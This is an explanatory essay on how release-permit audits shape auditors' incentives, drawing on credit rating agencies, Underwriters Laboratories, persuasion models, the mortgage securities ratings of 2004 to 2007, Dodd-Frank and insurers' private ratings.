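# Safety Audits as Permission to Release: Auditor Incentives and the Lessons for AI

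## What a release certificate is and how it changes an auditor's incentives

In a safety audit, somebody outside the company examines a product, a company or a claim. The audit usually ends in an attestation, a signed statement that what was examined meets stated criteria. Rating agencies sign such statements about bonds, laboratories about electrical appliances, and inspection bodies about medical devices. Accounting firms and specialist start-ups now sign them about artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

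A release certificate is an attestation that a company must have before it can release its product, either because the law requires it or because the customers who matter will not buy without it. For example, a company that wants to sell bonds to banks needs a high rating first if the banks may hold only highly rated bonds. Many other attestations are only advice, and a restaurant can open without a Michelin star. Because a release certificate works as a permit, its buyer may want the permit much more than the information in it.

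Everyone else mostly wants the information. An audit is informative if its result changes what a reasonable reader believes about the risk. What the auditor stands to gain or lose by signing strongly affects whether a release certificate still rests on an informative audit, and lawyers and economists have learned a fair amount about these incentives.

### The parties and the sources of a certificate's force

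Four parties have a stake in an audit. The auditee is the company whose product or practices are examined. The auditor examines them and signs the certificate. Third parties such as purchasing departments, investors, regulators and insurers rely on that signature. The fourth group is the people harmed if the certificate is wrong, who may never have heard of the auditor. For example, a hospital relies on the certificate for an implant, but the patient carries the implant, so a valid certificate can be enough for the hospital even when the implant is unsafe for the patient.

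In many of these markets, the auditee chooses and pays its auditor. This is called the auditee-pays model. Anyone can read a public rating, so each reader would rather let somebody else pay for it. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy (1999) points out in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* that charging the seller, who passes the cost on to buyers, avoids some of this free riding. One inspection for all buyers is also cheaper than a separate inspection by each.

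A certificate can get its force from several places, of which law is the most direct. In 1936 the US Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, barred them from buying bonds that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative" and referred them to published rating manuals for the definition. In doubtful cases, a bank needed the support of at least two manuals. By Partnoy's account, more than 1,000 of roughly 2,000 listed and publicly traded bond issues failed the new standard. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, says these rules gave private safety judgments "the force of law". In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, went further and tied the capital that securities dealers must hold to the ratings of a few recognised agencies.

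Customers can do the same without any statute. If large companies' purchasing rules require a software vendor to show a particular auditor's report, the vendor needs that report to sell to them. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), a study of the firms that now review AI systems for legal compliance, treats legally required audits as the exception and such market expectations as the likely rule.

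Insurers and courts also give certificates force, though less visibly. In 1901 several insurance companies set up Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American product-testing body, to test appliances for hazards that insurers would otherwise have to pay for. Manufacturers later also used the UL mark to protect themselves from liability when a product hurt someone. Courts helped make credit ratings matter. In the years before 1930, American judges were beginning to treat a good rating as a sign that a trustee had invested prudently. A certificate can draw on all of these sources at once. Insurers and manufacturers had their own reasons for wanting the UL mark, for instance, and the US workplace safety regulator at one time also named UL as one of two authorised testers for some of its procedures.

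### The regulatory license

In a 1999 article, Partnoy asked why credit rating agencies, the firms that grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, were growing richer and more important while their grades seemed to be getting less useful. The agencies had missed a series of large defaults, and often downgraded a borrower only after the bad news was public. If they were selling information, it was hard to explain why customers paid more as the information got worse.

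Partnoy argued that credit rating agencies had acquired a second product. When a regulator writes ratings into its rules, a good rating lowers the cost of complying with them, and an agency can charge for that saving whether or not the rating is informative. He called this product a "regulatory license", the valuable right that arises when a private body rather than the regulator determines what a legal rule means in practice.

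To show that the idea isn't specific to bonds, Partnoy invented a meat inspector named Upton Sinclair, Inc. At first no law requires Upton's seal. Shoppers pay a little more for meat that carries it because it has been accurate, and they stop if Upton starts approving bad meat. Then the Department of Agriculture rules that shoppers may buy only Grade A meat and that only approved raters, including Upton, may award the grade. Every seller now needs an approved rater, and sellers of meat bulked out with fat and filler will pay Upton well to approve it. Shoppers may object, but they cannot legally buy meat without a seal, so Upton now has to protect its reputation with the department rather than with them.

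The same article gives an example from financial markets. Some funds are barred from holding bonds below investment grade, the line that separates safer bonds from speculative ones. In the 1990s, banks sold these funds options on such bonds. A Merrill Lynch manager explained the appeal: "Here the call option is investment grade and the underlying is not." The option's rating made the purchase permissible, even though the fund took on the risk of the low-rated bond.

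The idea has limits, some of which Partnoy concedes. *Consumer Reports*, the American magazine that tests household goods, has kept its readers' trust for decades without a license. Credit ratings have also carried some information. Among bonds outstanding between 1900 and 1943, about 10% of those in Moody's top grade defaulted, compared with more than 40% of those it graded Ba, just below investment grade. Partnoy replies that such figures make the agencies look better than they are, since a downgrade often follows public bad news and can itself push a weak borrower towards default. This is a fair objection to the claim that ratings predict well, but it doesn't show that they predict nothing. And if judges were relying on ratings before any bank regulator did, regulation cannot be the whole reason the agencies became important. The safer reading of Partnoy is that a license *can* keep up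 a certificate's price after the certificate has stopped being informative, though how much information a given certificate has lost needs to be established case by case.

### The reputation argument

The older view is that auditors stay honest because their business depends on being trusted. In a 1763 lecture quoted by Partnoy, Adam Smith argued that a dealer who makes twenty contracts a day has more to lose from looking like a cheat than he could gain by cheating on any one of them. Likewise, an auditor with hundreds of clients who helps one of them deceive the public risks the credibility of all its audits for one small fee. As Langenbucher summarises the theory, such gatekeepers usually have less to gain from misconduct than their clients do, and more to lose. The argument is strongest where the client cannot go to market without the auditor's signature, since the auditor can then stop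 the misconduct by declining to sign.

The early history of UL fits this well. A manufacturer, delighted that his product had passed, gave each of four UL engineers a watch worth $4,000. The engineers told UL's president, and after what one account calls a "stormy hour" in the private office, the manufacturer left with all four watches. UL was then a non-profit and no regulation backed its label, so the label would have been worth nothing if people had stopped believing it.

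But the argument depends on several conditions, and Langenbucher lists the ways they fail. People must be able to tell afterwards that the auditor was wrong, and for many products they can't. No single client can account for too much of the auditor's fees. The auditor must expect to stay in business long enough for its reputation to matter. And the people who make the decision must bear the loss themselves. Even in a firm with a thousand clients, the partner who handles the biggest account may have no other, and that partner's income depends on keeping it. Consulting work for the same client makes the problem worse.

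Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, writes that gatekeepers may knowingly give up part of their reputational capital for more revenue, at least while new competitors find it hard to enter and legal liability stays low. Coffee adds that this willingness "may be the great lesson of the 2008 crisis".

So the two views disagree less than they seem to, because Partnoy accepts the reputation argument for a world without licenses. Reputation gives an auditor a reason to be honest if it loses clients, and their fees, once people stop believing it. But clients who still need the auditor's signature will stay, and a lenient auditor may even attract more of them.

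### Choosing the test

Even if the auditor is honest and reports every result, the auditee can gain a great deal by choosing what to test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this in a general form and illustrates it with a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run to persuade a sceptical judge. The numbers in that example apply directly to product safety.

Suppose 30 out of 100 products are safe. Everyone knows the proportion, but nobody knows which products are safe. A regulator allows a product's release if it has at least a 50% chance of being safe. With no test, each product has a 30% chance, so the regulator blocks them all. With a perfect test, the regulator allows the 30 safe ones. The company can get more than 30 released by using a less accurate test that also passes some unsafe products.

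If the test passes all 30 safe products and 3/7 of the 70 unsafe ones, 60 products pass, 30 of them unsafe. A product that passes therefore has exactly a 50% chance of being safe, and the regulator allows its release. The company has doubled the number of products it can sell. The regulator knows precisely how the test works and why the company chose it, but it is still rational to accept the result.

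The general rule is short. Write *p* for the share of products that are safe and *t* for the chance of safety that release requires, with *p* below *t*. The company's best test passes every safe product and a fraction *p*(1 − *t*) / ((1 − *p*)*t*) of the unsafe ones. The share of products that reach the market is then *p*/*t*. With 30% of products safe, the required chance makes a large difference:

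| Chance of safety required for release | Products released, of 100 | Unsafe products among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 |

This test is informative, since a fail proves that the product is unsafe and a pass raises the chance of safety from 30% to 50%. But it doesn't help the regulator make more correct decisions. If the regulator blocks everything without testing, it is right about 70 products. If it follows the test, it correctly blocks 40 and correctly releases 30, which is also 70. The company gets the whole gain, and the people who use the 30 unsafe products that are released bear the harm.

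In practice, scope narrowing replaces the weighted coin that decides which unsafe products pass. It means limiting an examination so that a pass is true but gives little information about the risk that matters. Suppose that 40 of the 70 unsafe products have a battery that can overheat and the other 30 have faulty software. An audit that covers only the battery fails the first 40 and passes everything else, which is exactly the same result as the prosecutor's best test. Every certificate is accurate because every product that passes has a sound battery.

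The result rests on strong assumptions. The company chooses the test before it knows the result and cannot alter or hide the result. The regulator knows how the test is designed, shares the company's view of how many products are safe, updates its beliefs correctly, and allows release when the probability of safety exactly meets the threshold. Some of these assumptions matter more than others. If the regulator requires a 51% chance that the product is safe, the company has to tighten its test only slightly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* drops the assumption of honest reporting. In its model, the sender can dictate the message with some probability, and the reader cannot tell whether this has happened. A regulator who accounts for this possibility must discount even a good report.

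Knowing the test design matters because outsiders often see only how many products pass. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) reverses the prosecutor example, asking what someone could infer from a conviction rate of 40% alone. If every conviction came from a prosecutor using the best possible investigation, half of the convicted and none of the acquitted were guilty, so 20% of all defendants were guilty. At the other extreme, all of the convicted and almost half of the acquitted might be guilty, which gives nearly 70%. A published pass rate alone leaves just as much uncertainty about how many products are safe.

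*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) suggests that weak tests of this sort will be common wherever sellers choose the test. It finds that simple pass/fail certificates are then likely to dominate the market, and that a planner acting for society could improve outcomes by setting a higher standard.

### Passing or failing a paying client

Now suppose the auditor decides whether a product can be released, and it knows from its examination that the product is unsafe. If it fails the product, the client leaves and the auditor loses $10 million in future fees. If it passes the product, it loses nothing unless somebody later traces the harm back to the audit, in which case it loses $50 million through damages, departing clients and perhaps the loss of its accreditation.

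With a 5% chance of discovery, passing costs the auditor $2.5 million on average (5% of $50 million), well below the $10 million that failing costs. With a 30% chance, passing costs $15 million on average, so failing is cheaper. The two cost the same at 20% (10 divided by 50). Partnoy states the general rule in a footnote, which is that a firm will harm its own reputation if it expects the profit from doing so to exceed the loss.

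The calculation assumes an auditor that cares only about money, treats a small chance of a large loss as equal to its average, and is certain to lose the client if it refuses. Real people also have consciences and professional pride, and the UL engineers gave back their watches. But several ordinary features of auditing make passing more attractive than the calculation suggests. One is the delay before discovery. If discovery takes ten years and the firm discounts future money at 7% a year, a $50 million loss is equivalent to about $25 million today. The break-even chance of discovery rises to 39%, so passing pays even when the chance is 30%.

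Doubt has a similar effect. Auditors rarely know that a product is unsafe. If an auditor thinks there is a 40% chance that it is, and a 30% chance that an unsafe product would be discovered, the average loss from certifying it is 0.4 × 0.3 × $50 million, or $6 million, where $50 million is the loss if the problem is discovered. That is less than the fees at stake, so the auditor has a financial reason to stay in doubt and skip the extra test that might settle the question.

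Liability law affects how much an auditor stands to lose, and the people harmed often have weak legal claims. Judges have long worried about exposing auditors to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", as Benjamin Cardozo put it in 1931. Langenbucher notes that neither American nor German law has made auditors strictly liable to outside investors in financial markets, even after the accounting frauds at Enron and Wirecard.

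The regulatory license also affects this calculation. Suppose that $35 million of the $50 million loss is business that would leave if the auditor looked unreliable, and the other $15 million is damages. If clients need only an approved signature, the auditor keeps that business unless the regulator withdraws its approval. The possible loss then falls to $15 million, and honesty is more profitable only if the chance of discovery exceeds 67%.

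Over many years, decisions like these can lead to capture, in which an auditor or regulator drifts towards serving the party it examines, even without bribes. An auditor that settles each close call in favour of a client it wants to keep will come to see cases it would once have clearly failed as close calls.

### Shopping for a certificate

If an auditor honestly refuses to certify a product, the company can engage in auditor shopping, which means approaching several auditors and using the most lenient. Suppose each auditor independently passes an unsafe product 20% of the time, by mistake or out of leniency. The probability that three auditors all refuse is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so a company that approaches three gets its certificate 49% of the time. With five auditors, the figure is 67%.

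The damage to the certificate is easier to see with the earlier 100 products, 30 of them safe. Let every auditor pass every safe product, and let the makers of the unsafe ones keep trying:

| Auditors each company may try | Chance that an unsafe product gets a certificate | Products certified, of 100 | Share of certified products that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 44 | 68% |
| 3 | 49% | 64 | 47% |
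| 5 | 67% | 77 | 39% |

If each company gets one try, a certificate comfortably meets the regulator's 50% threshold. With three tries it no longer does, even though every auditor is as careful as before. A regulator who requires only a certificate admits all 77 products, including some it would reject if it could see the refusals.

This calculation depends heavily on the auditors' errors being independent. If every auditor ran the same test and made the same mistakes, a second opinion would leave the chance at 20%. Auditors that share a published standard probably fall between these two cases. The calculation also assumes that audits cost little compared with the value of release, and that no auditor hears about earlier refusals.

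Shopping also affects the auditor's decision. An auditor who expects the client to get a signature from someone else can reason that refusing would cost $10 million and protect nobody.

### Why a monopoly certifier may reveal only a minimum

A single certifier would end shopping among competing auditors, but a monopolist has its own reasons for telling the public very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that can discover a seller's private information and chooses how much of it to disclose to buyers. In a certain class of markets, the monopolist does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and it still captures a large share of the gains from trade.

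For example, say a good is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to a buyer. Only sellers know what their goods are worth, and buyers assume that a good without a certificate is worthless. Suppose first that the certifier charges every seller the same fee and publishes the exact value of each good it certifies. Only sellers whose goods are worth more than the fee will pay it. The certifier earns the most by charging $50, because half of all sellers then pay and it earns an average of $25 per seller.

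Now suppose the certifier again charges $50 but publishes only that the seller hired it. If every seller buys the certificate, a certified good is worth $50 on average and buyers pay $50 for it. A seller who refuses gets nothing, so sellers are willing to pay up to the full $50 for the certificate. The certifier earns $50 per seller, twice as much as before, without telling buyers anything about quality. If some goods were so dangerous that they were worth less than nothing, the certifier would have to screen them out to keep buyers in the market, which is where the minimal standard comes from.

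The fee structure explains part of this. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, show that a certifier free to charge more for a better certificate can publish everything it finds and still earn its maximum profit. In the example, it would charge each seller the full value of their good, again $50 on average. With a flat fee, it can earn that profit only by blurring the differences between good and bad sellers so that all of them will pay. In the model, flat fees therefore make the market less transparent without changing profits or the efficiency of trade. This is awkward for reformers who want flat fees because they think a certifier paid more for a better result will be tempted to inflate it.

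All of this assumes that the certifier learns the true quality, commits to a disclosure rule in advance and never lies. It also assumes that sellers' quality is fixed, so the certificate cannot spur them to improve, and that buyers understand the rule and assume the worst about anything uncertified. Safety regulation differs in an important way, because an unsafe product may be very valuable to its buyer but harm somebody else. A standard just high enough to keep buyers buying could therefore be far too low.

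Real certifiers behave somewhat like this. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, observe that bodies such as UL, which give participating firms a pass/fail label, typically keep the exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost.

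Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, the opposite of what the shopping calculation would suggest. The results differ because buyers in Lizzeri's model read the certificate and pay more for a good they understand better, while companies that shop for an auditor only want a signature. Evidence from credit ratings fits the shopping account better, at least for that market. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the rise of a third agency, Fitch, in an industry that Moody's and S&P had dominated. As Fitch grew, the two incumbents' ratings went up, matched market prices less closely and became worse at predicting default. Becker and Milbourn offer several possible explanations, so the finding does not prove that shopping was the cause.

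### When the permit is worth more than the information

Lizzeri's certifier finds out the truth before deciding how much of it to publish, but a certifier that sells permits may not investigate at all. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models an agency whose ratings inform investors and are also used by regulators to decide what institutions such as banks may hold. The agency charges a flat fee and chooses its own disclosure rule. If the regulatory advantage of a high rating is large enough, the agency makes more profit by giving out high ratings without gathering information.

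A simple example, much cruder than their model, shows the mechanism. An agency can rate 100 bonds, of which 60 are good. Examining a bond costs $0.5 million. Investors will pay $4 million more for a bond that an honest examination has shown to be good. A top rating also carries a permit worth a further amount, *V*, and the agency can charge issuers the full value of the rating.

If the agency examines all the bonds and gives top ratings only to the good ones, it earns 60 × (4 + *V*) million dollars less $50 million in costs, or 190 + 60*V* million. If it examines nothing and gives all 100 a top rating, investors see that the rating is uninformative and pay nothing extra for it, but the permit keeps its value, so the agency earns 100*V* million. Examining nothing is more profitable once *V* passes $4.75 million. With a permit worth $2 million, the agency makes $310 million if it examines the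 bonds and $200 million if it doesn't. With a permit worth $8 million, the figures are $670 million and $800 million.

In this example, the ratings become worthless as information even though nobody is deceived about the bonds. The agency can keep selling them because the regulator still accepts them. Its incentives would change if the regulator reduced that privilege, or withdrew it from an agency that had stopped examining the bonds.

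In the full model, however, Opp and colleagues find that rules favouring highly rated securities may raise or lower the information in ratings, depending on the circumstances. Such rules always increase the volume of highly rated securities. A rise in top ratings after a rule change is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that an agency has stopped doing its work. A better check is whether the same grade still carries the same risk of default.

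*Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* applies that check to the SEC's 1975 rules, which made ratings more valuable and made it harder for new agencies to enter the market. Firms with a given rating were more likely to default or suffer worsening finances if they had received it after the change. Firms that started at Baa, the lowest investment grade, were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade than firms that had started at Baa under the old rules. This suggests that a given rating came to indicate more risk once it also served as a permit, and the study concludes that agencies inflated ratings because the SEC had given them market power. However, the comparison cannot rule out that something else made companies riskier in the later period in ways the agencies failed to foresee. It also cannot separate the effect of higher demand for ratings from the effect of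 the barriers to entry, because the SEC changed both at once.

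## Credit ratings and the mortgage securities of 2004 to 2007

S&P and Fitch grade a borrower's chance of default on a scale that runs from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC down to D for default. Plus and minus signs split most of these grades into smaller steps, called notches. Bonds at BBB− or above are investment grade. Moody's uses slightly different letters, and it grades by expected loss, which also depends on how much investors recover after a default.

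A rating ranks a bond against other bonds and places it in a class that should carry roughly the same risk from one decade to the next. An investor choosing between two bonds mainly needs the ranking, while a regulator needs the risk in each class to stay stable. If BBB bonds gradually become riskier, a rule that limits pension funds to investment-grade bonds becomes looser without anyone changing it.

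By the early 2000s, American rules of this kind covered banks, insurers, pension funds and money market funds. The SEC calls the agencies it recognises Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations, and for decades after 1975 it recognised very few. The Canadian agency DBRS became only the fourth on the list when the SEC added it in February 2003.

### What official recognition was worth

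*Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) uses the 2003 recognition of DBRS to estimate how much the regulatory use of ratings affects companies' borrowing costs. DBRS was already rating American companies, so its recognition meant only that regulators would now accept its ratings, and revealed nothing new about any borrower. If ratings had mattered only as information, bond yields should not have changed.

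Companies' borrowing costs moved in the direction that the DBRS rating implied. Where DBRS rated a company one notch higher, the company's cost of debt fell by 39 basis points (0.39 percentage points), or $1.95 million a year on a $500 million bond. For comparison, S&P's published price in 2008 for rating most corporate bonds was at most 4.25 basis points, or $212,500 for a bond of that size.

The effect came mainly from companies that DBRS rated higher than the other agencies did, as one would expect if the rating's new value was as a permit. If the SEC's approval had instead mattered because investors took it as evidence that DBRS was competent, a low DBRS rating should have hurt a company about as much as a high one helped.

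### From investor payment to issuer payment

The agencies originally made their money from investor subscriptions. Demand fell after the crash of 1929, which they had done little to anticipate. The Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* quotes an academic who describes the business as stagnant for decades afterwards. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970. The economist Lawrence White notes that cheap photocopying arrived around then, which made it hard to stop subscribers from passing the ratings on to people who hadn't paid.

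S&P began charging issuers in 1974, four years after Moody's, so in the interim the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while it charged investors, and rose to match them after it began charging issuers. They rose only for bonds with high expected fees or low credit quality, where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

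This is good evidence that payment affects ratings, but higher ratings are not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examined the two switches and found that the issuer-paid agency became relatively more accurate and quicker at predicting default. A plausible reason is that agencies consider a company's confidential information only when the company pays them, so the fee may have given the agency better information as well as a conflict of interest. For ordinary corporate bonds in the 1970s, the better information may well have had the larger effect.

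### How a pool of mortgages became AAA

Suppose a bank buys 100 mortgages and puts them in a trust, which sells claims on the homeowners' payments. The claims are divided into layers called tranches, and the bottom tranches absorb losses first. Suppose also that the bottom tranches absorb the losses from the first 15 defaults, and that a loan that defaults becomes worthless. Investors in the top tranche, which makes up 85% of the deal, then lose money only if at least 16 loans default. If each loan has a 5% chance of default and the loans default independently, the chance of that is about 1 in 27,000. A pool of fairly risky loans can therefore produce mostly AAA securities.

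Banks then pooled the harder-to-sell lower tranches of many such deals into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and divided those into tranches too. Most CDO notes issued before mid-2007 were also rated AAA.

Investors accept the lowest yields on AAA securities, so a bank earned more from a deal if more of it was AAA. An early version of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how banks put CDO deals together using the agency's rating software, to which their staff had free access. The staff could run a proposed deal through the software, see how large a AAA tranche the model would allow, change the assets or the tranches, and run it again. When they approached the agency, they usually knew roughly what its model would produce.

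The bank then sent its terms to the agency, where a business manager passed them to the analysts. The bank often had not yet bought all the assets, so the analysts graded the pool it expected to have. The bank and the agency could argue about the assumptions. If they failed to agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and take the deal to another agency.

A deal usually could not proceed without its ratings. Under the offering document for one CDO, Independence III, the top notes could be issued only if both S&P and Moody's gave them their highest grade. An agency that held out for a smaller AAA tranche therefore risked losing most of its fee, from a bank that would have more deals to rate the next month. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to about $2.26 billion in 2007, and structured products supplied much of the growth.

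The ratings failed on a far larger scale than corporate bond ratings ever had. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The Senate investigation found that the agencies had cut more than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk, meaning below investment grade.

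Many holders of AAA tranches eventually got most of their money back despite the downgrades. The ratings also still ranked securities by risk to some extent. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), which defends issuer payment, notes that lower-rated mortgage securities and CDOs defaulted more often over ten years than higher-rated ones. But a correct ranking was little help to a bank or insurer whose capital requirement depended on a AAA rating, because it needed AAA to mean the same very low risk of default as before.

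### Adjustments beyond the agency's own model

Griffin and Tang obtained the data that one of the three big agencies had used to rate 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. This let them compare the model's recommendations with the agency's decisions. The model looked fairly standard, and a simple simulation they built from the same average inputs gave similar answers (a correlation of 0.82). The AAA share the agency approved had a much weaker correlation with the model's output (0.49).

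In 84% of deals, the agency approved a larger AAA tranche than the model implied. The average addition was 12.1% of the whole deal. The weakest deals got the most help:

| Deals, by how much AAA the model allowed | AAA share from the model | AAA share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | 85.3% | about 85% |

Griffin and Tang checked some of the obvious good reasons an analyst might have to overrule the model, such as an experienced manager, insurance or extra collateral, and none explained the adjustments. Deals with large adjustments were also downgraded more severely than the others (Griffin and Tang 2012), though they should have performed about as well if the analysts had been adding sound judgment.

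The draft also reports that more than nine in ten AAA tranches met only the agency's AA standard until around 1 April 2007, when new deals began to comply exactly with the AAA standard. The looser standard mattered less than the adjustments, and it added about 2.7% of AAA to a typical deal. Griffin and Tang estimate that without the looser standard and the adjustments, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB. They put the resulting overvaluation at about $86 billion across the 916 deals.

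Shopping explains part of this, but perhaps not most of it. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If banks had simply dropped the stricter agency, the tranches with one rating should have done worse. The two agencies disagreed considerably about the risk in the same deal, yet typically approved AAA tranches of identical size. An agency tended to raise the AAA size it approved when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. So a bank could often benefit from competition without leaving an agency, because the agency would match its rival's offer.

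### Could it have been honest error?

The agencies said in their defence that they had made the same mistake as everyone else. Deven Sharma, then president of S&P, told Congress in October 2008 that "virtually no one" had anticipated what was happening. He also said that an SEC examination covering more than two million emails had found no evidence that S&P lowered its standards to please issuers. The banks that built these securities lost tens of billions of dollars on the ones they kept, and presumably would not have kept them if they had known how little the securities were worth.

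The mathematics makes such a mistake easy. Suppose the 100 mortgages, each still with a 5% chance of default, don't default independently. There is a 5% chance that house prices fall across the country, in which case each loan has a 43% chance of default. Otherwise the chance is 3%. The average is still 5% (0.05 × 43% plus 0.95 × 3%), so a model based only on individual loans would give the same result as before. But in a national fall about 43 loans default, far more than the 15 that the bottom tranches can absorb, so the chance that the AAA tranche loses money rises from 1 in 27,000 to about 1 in 20.

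Past data can do little to settle which case applies, because a national fall is rare and may not appear in it at all. *When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026) proves that a model can match any finite set of historical summary statistics and still be wrong about the extreme losses that a AAA rating is supposed to rule out. It suggests that agencies state their assumptions instead. In its example, a security has a 99.99% chance of surviving if defaults are as correlated as they have been on average, 92% under moderate stress and 65% under severe stress.

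Model error was probably a large part of the failure. Griffin and Tang estimate that the average AAA security would have been rated BBB if the agency had followed its own rules. The agencies eventually cut most subprime AAA ratings to junk, which is below BBB. The comparison is rough because the two groups of securities differ, but it suggests that the model was badly wrong even before anyone adjusted it.

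Incentives probably contributed to the errors. An honest mistake about house prices doesn't explain why the agency enlarged the AAA tranche most where its own model gave the most conservative results. Some analysts also had doubts at the time. One wrote in an email that the firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, and that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

Free access to the software also made honest errors more dangerous. Suppose the model is right on average but overrates some kinds of loan and underrates others. A bank that can test pools in advance will fill them with the overrated loans. The model's errors then no longer cancel out, and the ratings get worse as the bank designs more deals with it. In October 2007 Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, described the general problem to his board. "Ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", he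 wrote, because issuers want high ratings, investors dislike downgrades and bankers try to game the agencies (quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*).

### Why corporate ratings held up better

The same agencies rated ordinary corporate bonds throughout this period, and issuers paid for those ratings too, but the corporate ratings did not collapse in a comparable way. Issuer payment alone therefore cannot explain why the mortgage ratings collapsed.

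A company that wants to sell bonds to the American public has little opportunity to shop for a better rating. Becker and Milbourn explain that Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds issued publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. The agencies can do this because public companies must publish their accounts. But the bank arranging a CDO could prevent an unwelcome rating by withholding information about the assets.

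A company is also much harder to redesign to suit a rating model. A bank could replace the loans in a pool, but a company can't quickly replace its factories. The agencies had also rated companies through many recessions, while many of the mortgage products had never been through a national fall in house prices.

Corporate ratings may still have suffered from competition. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the fact that Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. In the median industry, its share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. Ratings also rose modestly, with a 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share associated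 with a one-notch improvement for about one company in five.

Since hiring Fitch doesn't stop Moody's and S&P from rating a company, Becker and Milbourn doubt that shopping caused this. They think competition reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting. But the result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and inflated ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Even if Becker and Milbourn are right, the change was small compared with what happened to mortgage securities, and they warn against applying their result to those securities.

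### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, and two of its provisions dealt with the causes discussed here. Section 939A was meant to reduce the legal demand for ratings. It required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. In 2012 the Comptroller of the Currency, whose predecessor had written the 1936 rule, dropped ratings from the definition of an investment-grade security. National banks could still consult ratings, but they now had to judge for themselves whether an issuer was able to pay.

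Section 939F required the SEC to study a system in which an independent body, rather than the bank, would assign an agency to each new structured security. The issuer would still pay, but an agency could no longer win business by being lenient. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following May. It never adopted the system, so banks continued to choose who rated their deals.

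Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping inflates ratings but argues that removing the incentive would not by itself make them accurate. An agency that is assigned, rather than chosen by the issuer, has less reason to please the issuer, but also little reason to invest in a better model if it gets its share of the work anyway. Assignment would have helped most with the adjustments that Griffin and Tang found and least with the mistaken view of house prices.

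### Private ratings and American life insurers

Section 939A applies to federal rules, but American insurers answer mainly to the states. The states coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), and their capital rules still depend on ratings. An insurer must hold capital against each bond, but it needs less for a bond with a better rating. The NAIC's own staff grade a small number of securities. For most of the rest, the rules have accepted the grade of a recognised agency.

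Until 2021 these rules had six categories. An insurer held 0.39% of a bond's value as capital whether the bond was AAA or A−, so it could choose the A− bond and earn a higher yield without holding more capital. The NAIC replaced the six categories with twenty, under which the charge is 0.16% for AAA and 1.02% for A−. On $1 billion of A− bonds, the basic charge rose from $3.9 million to $10.2 million. The new scale followed risk more closely, but it also made each rating notch more valuable to the insurer.

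Insurers could gain rating notches from private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to the party that pays and a few others. Capital rules treat these the same as public ratings. According to Institutional Investor, life insurers held $481 billion of privately rated assets by the end of 2025, up from $46 billion, and these assets had grown from 1.5% to 12% of their bond portfolios. Most of the ratings come from Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, which the SEC recognised in 2003.

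*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculated how much the new scale would raise each insurer's charges on the bonds it already held. Insurers that faced larger increases later moved further into privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found the same pattern, which appeared among large insurers as early as 2018, after the NAIC had proposed the change but before it took effect. Insurers say they use private ratings to keep sensitive information confidential, but confidentiality alone would not explain why those facing larger increases moved further into these bonds.

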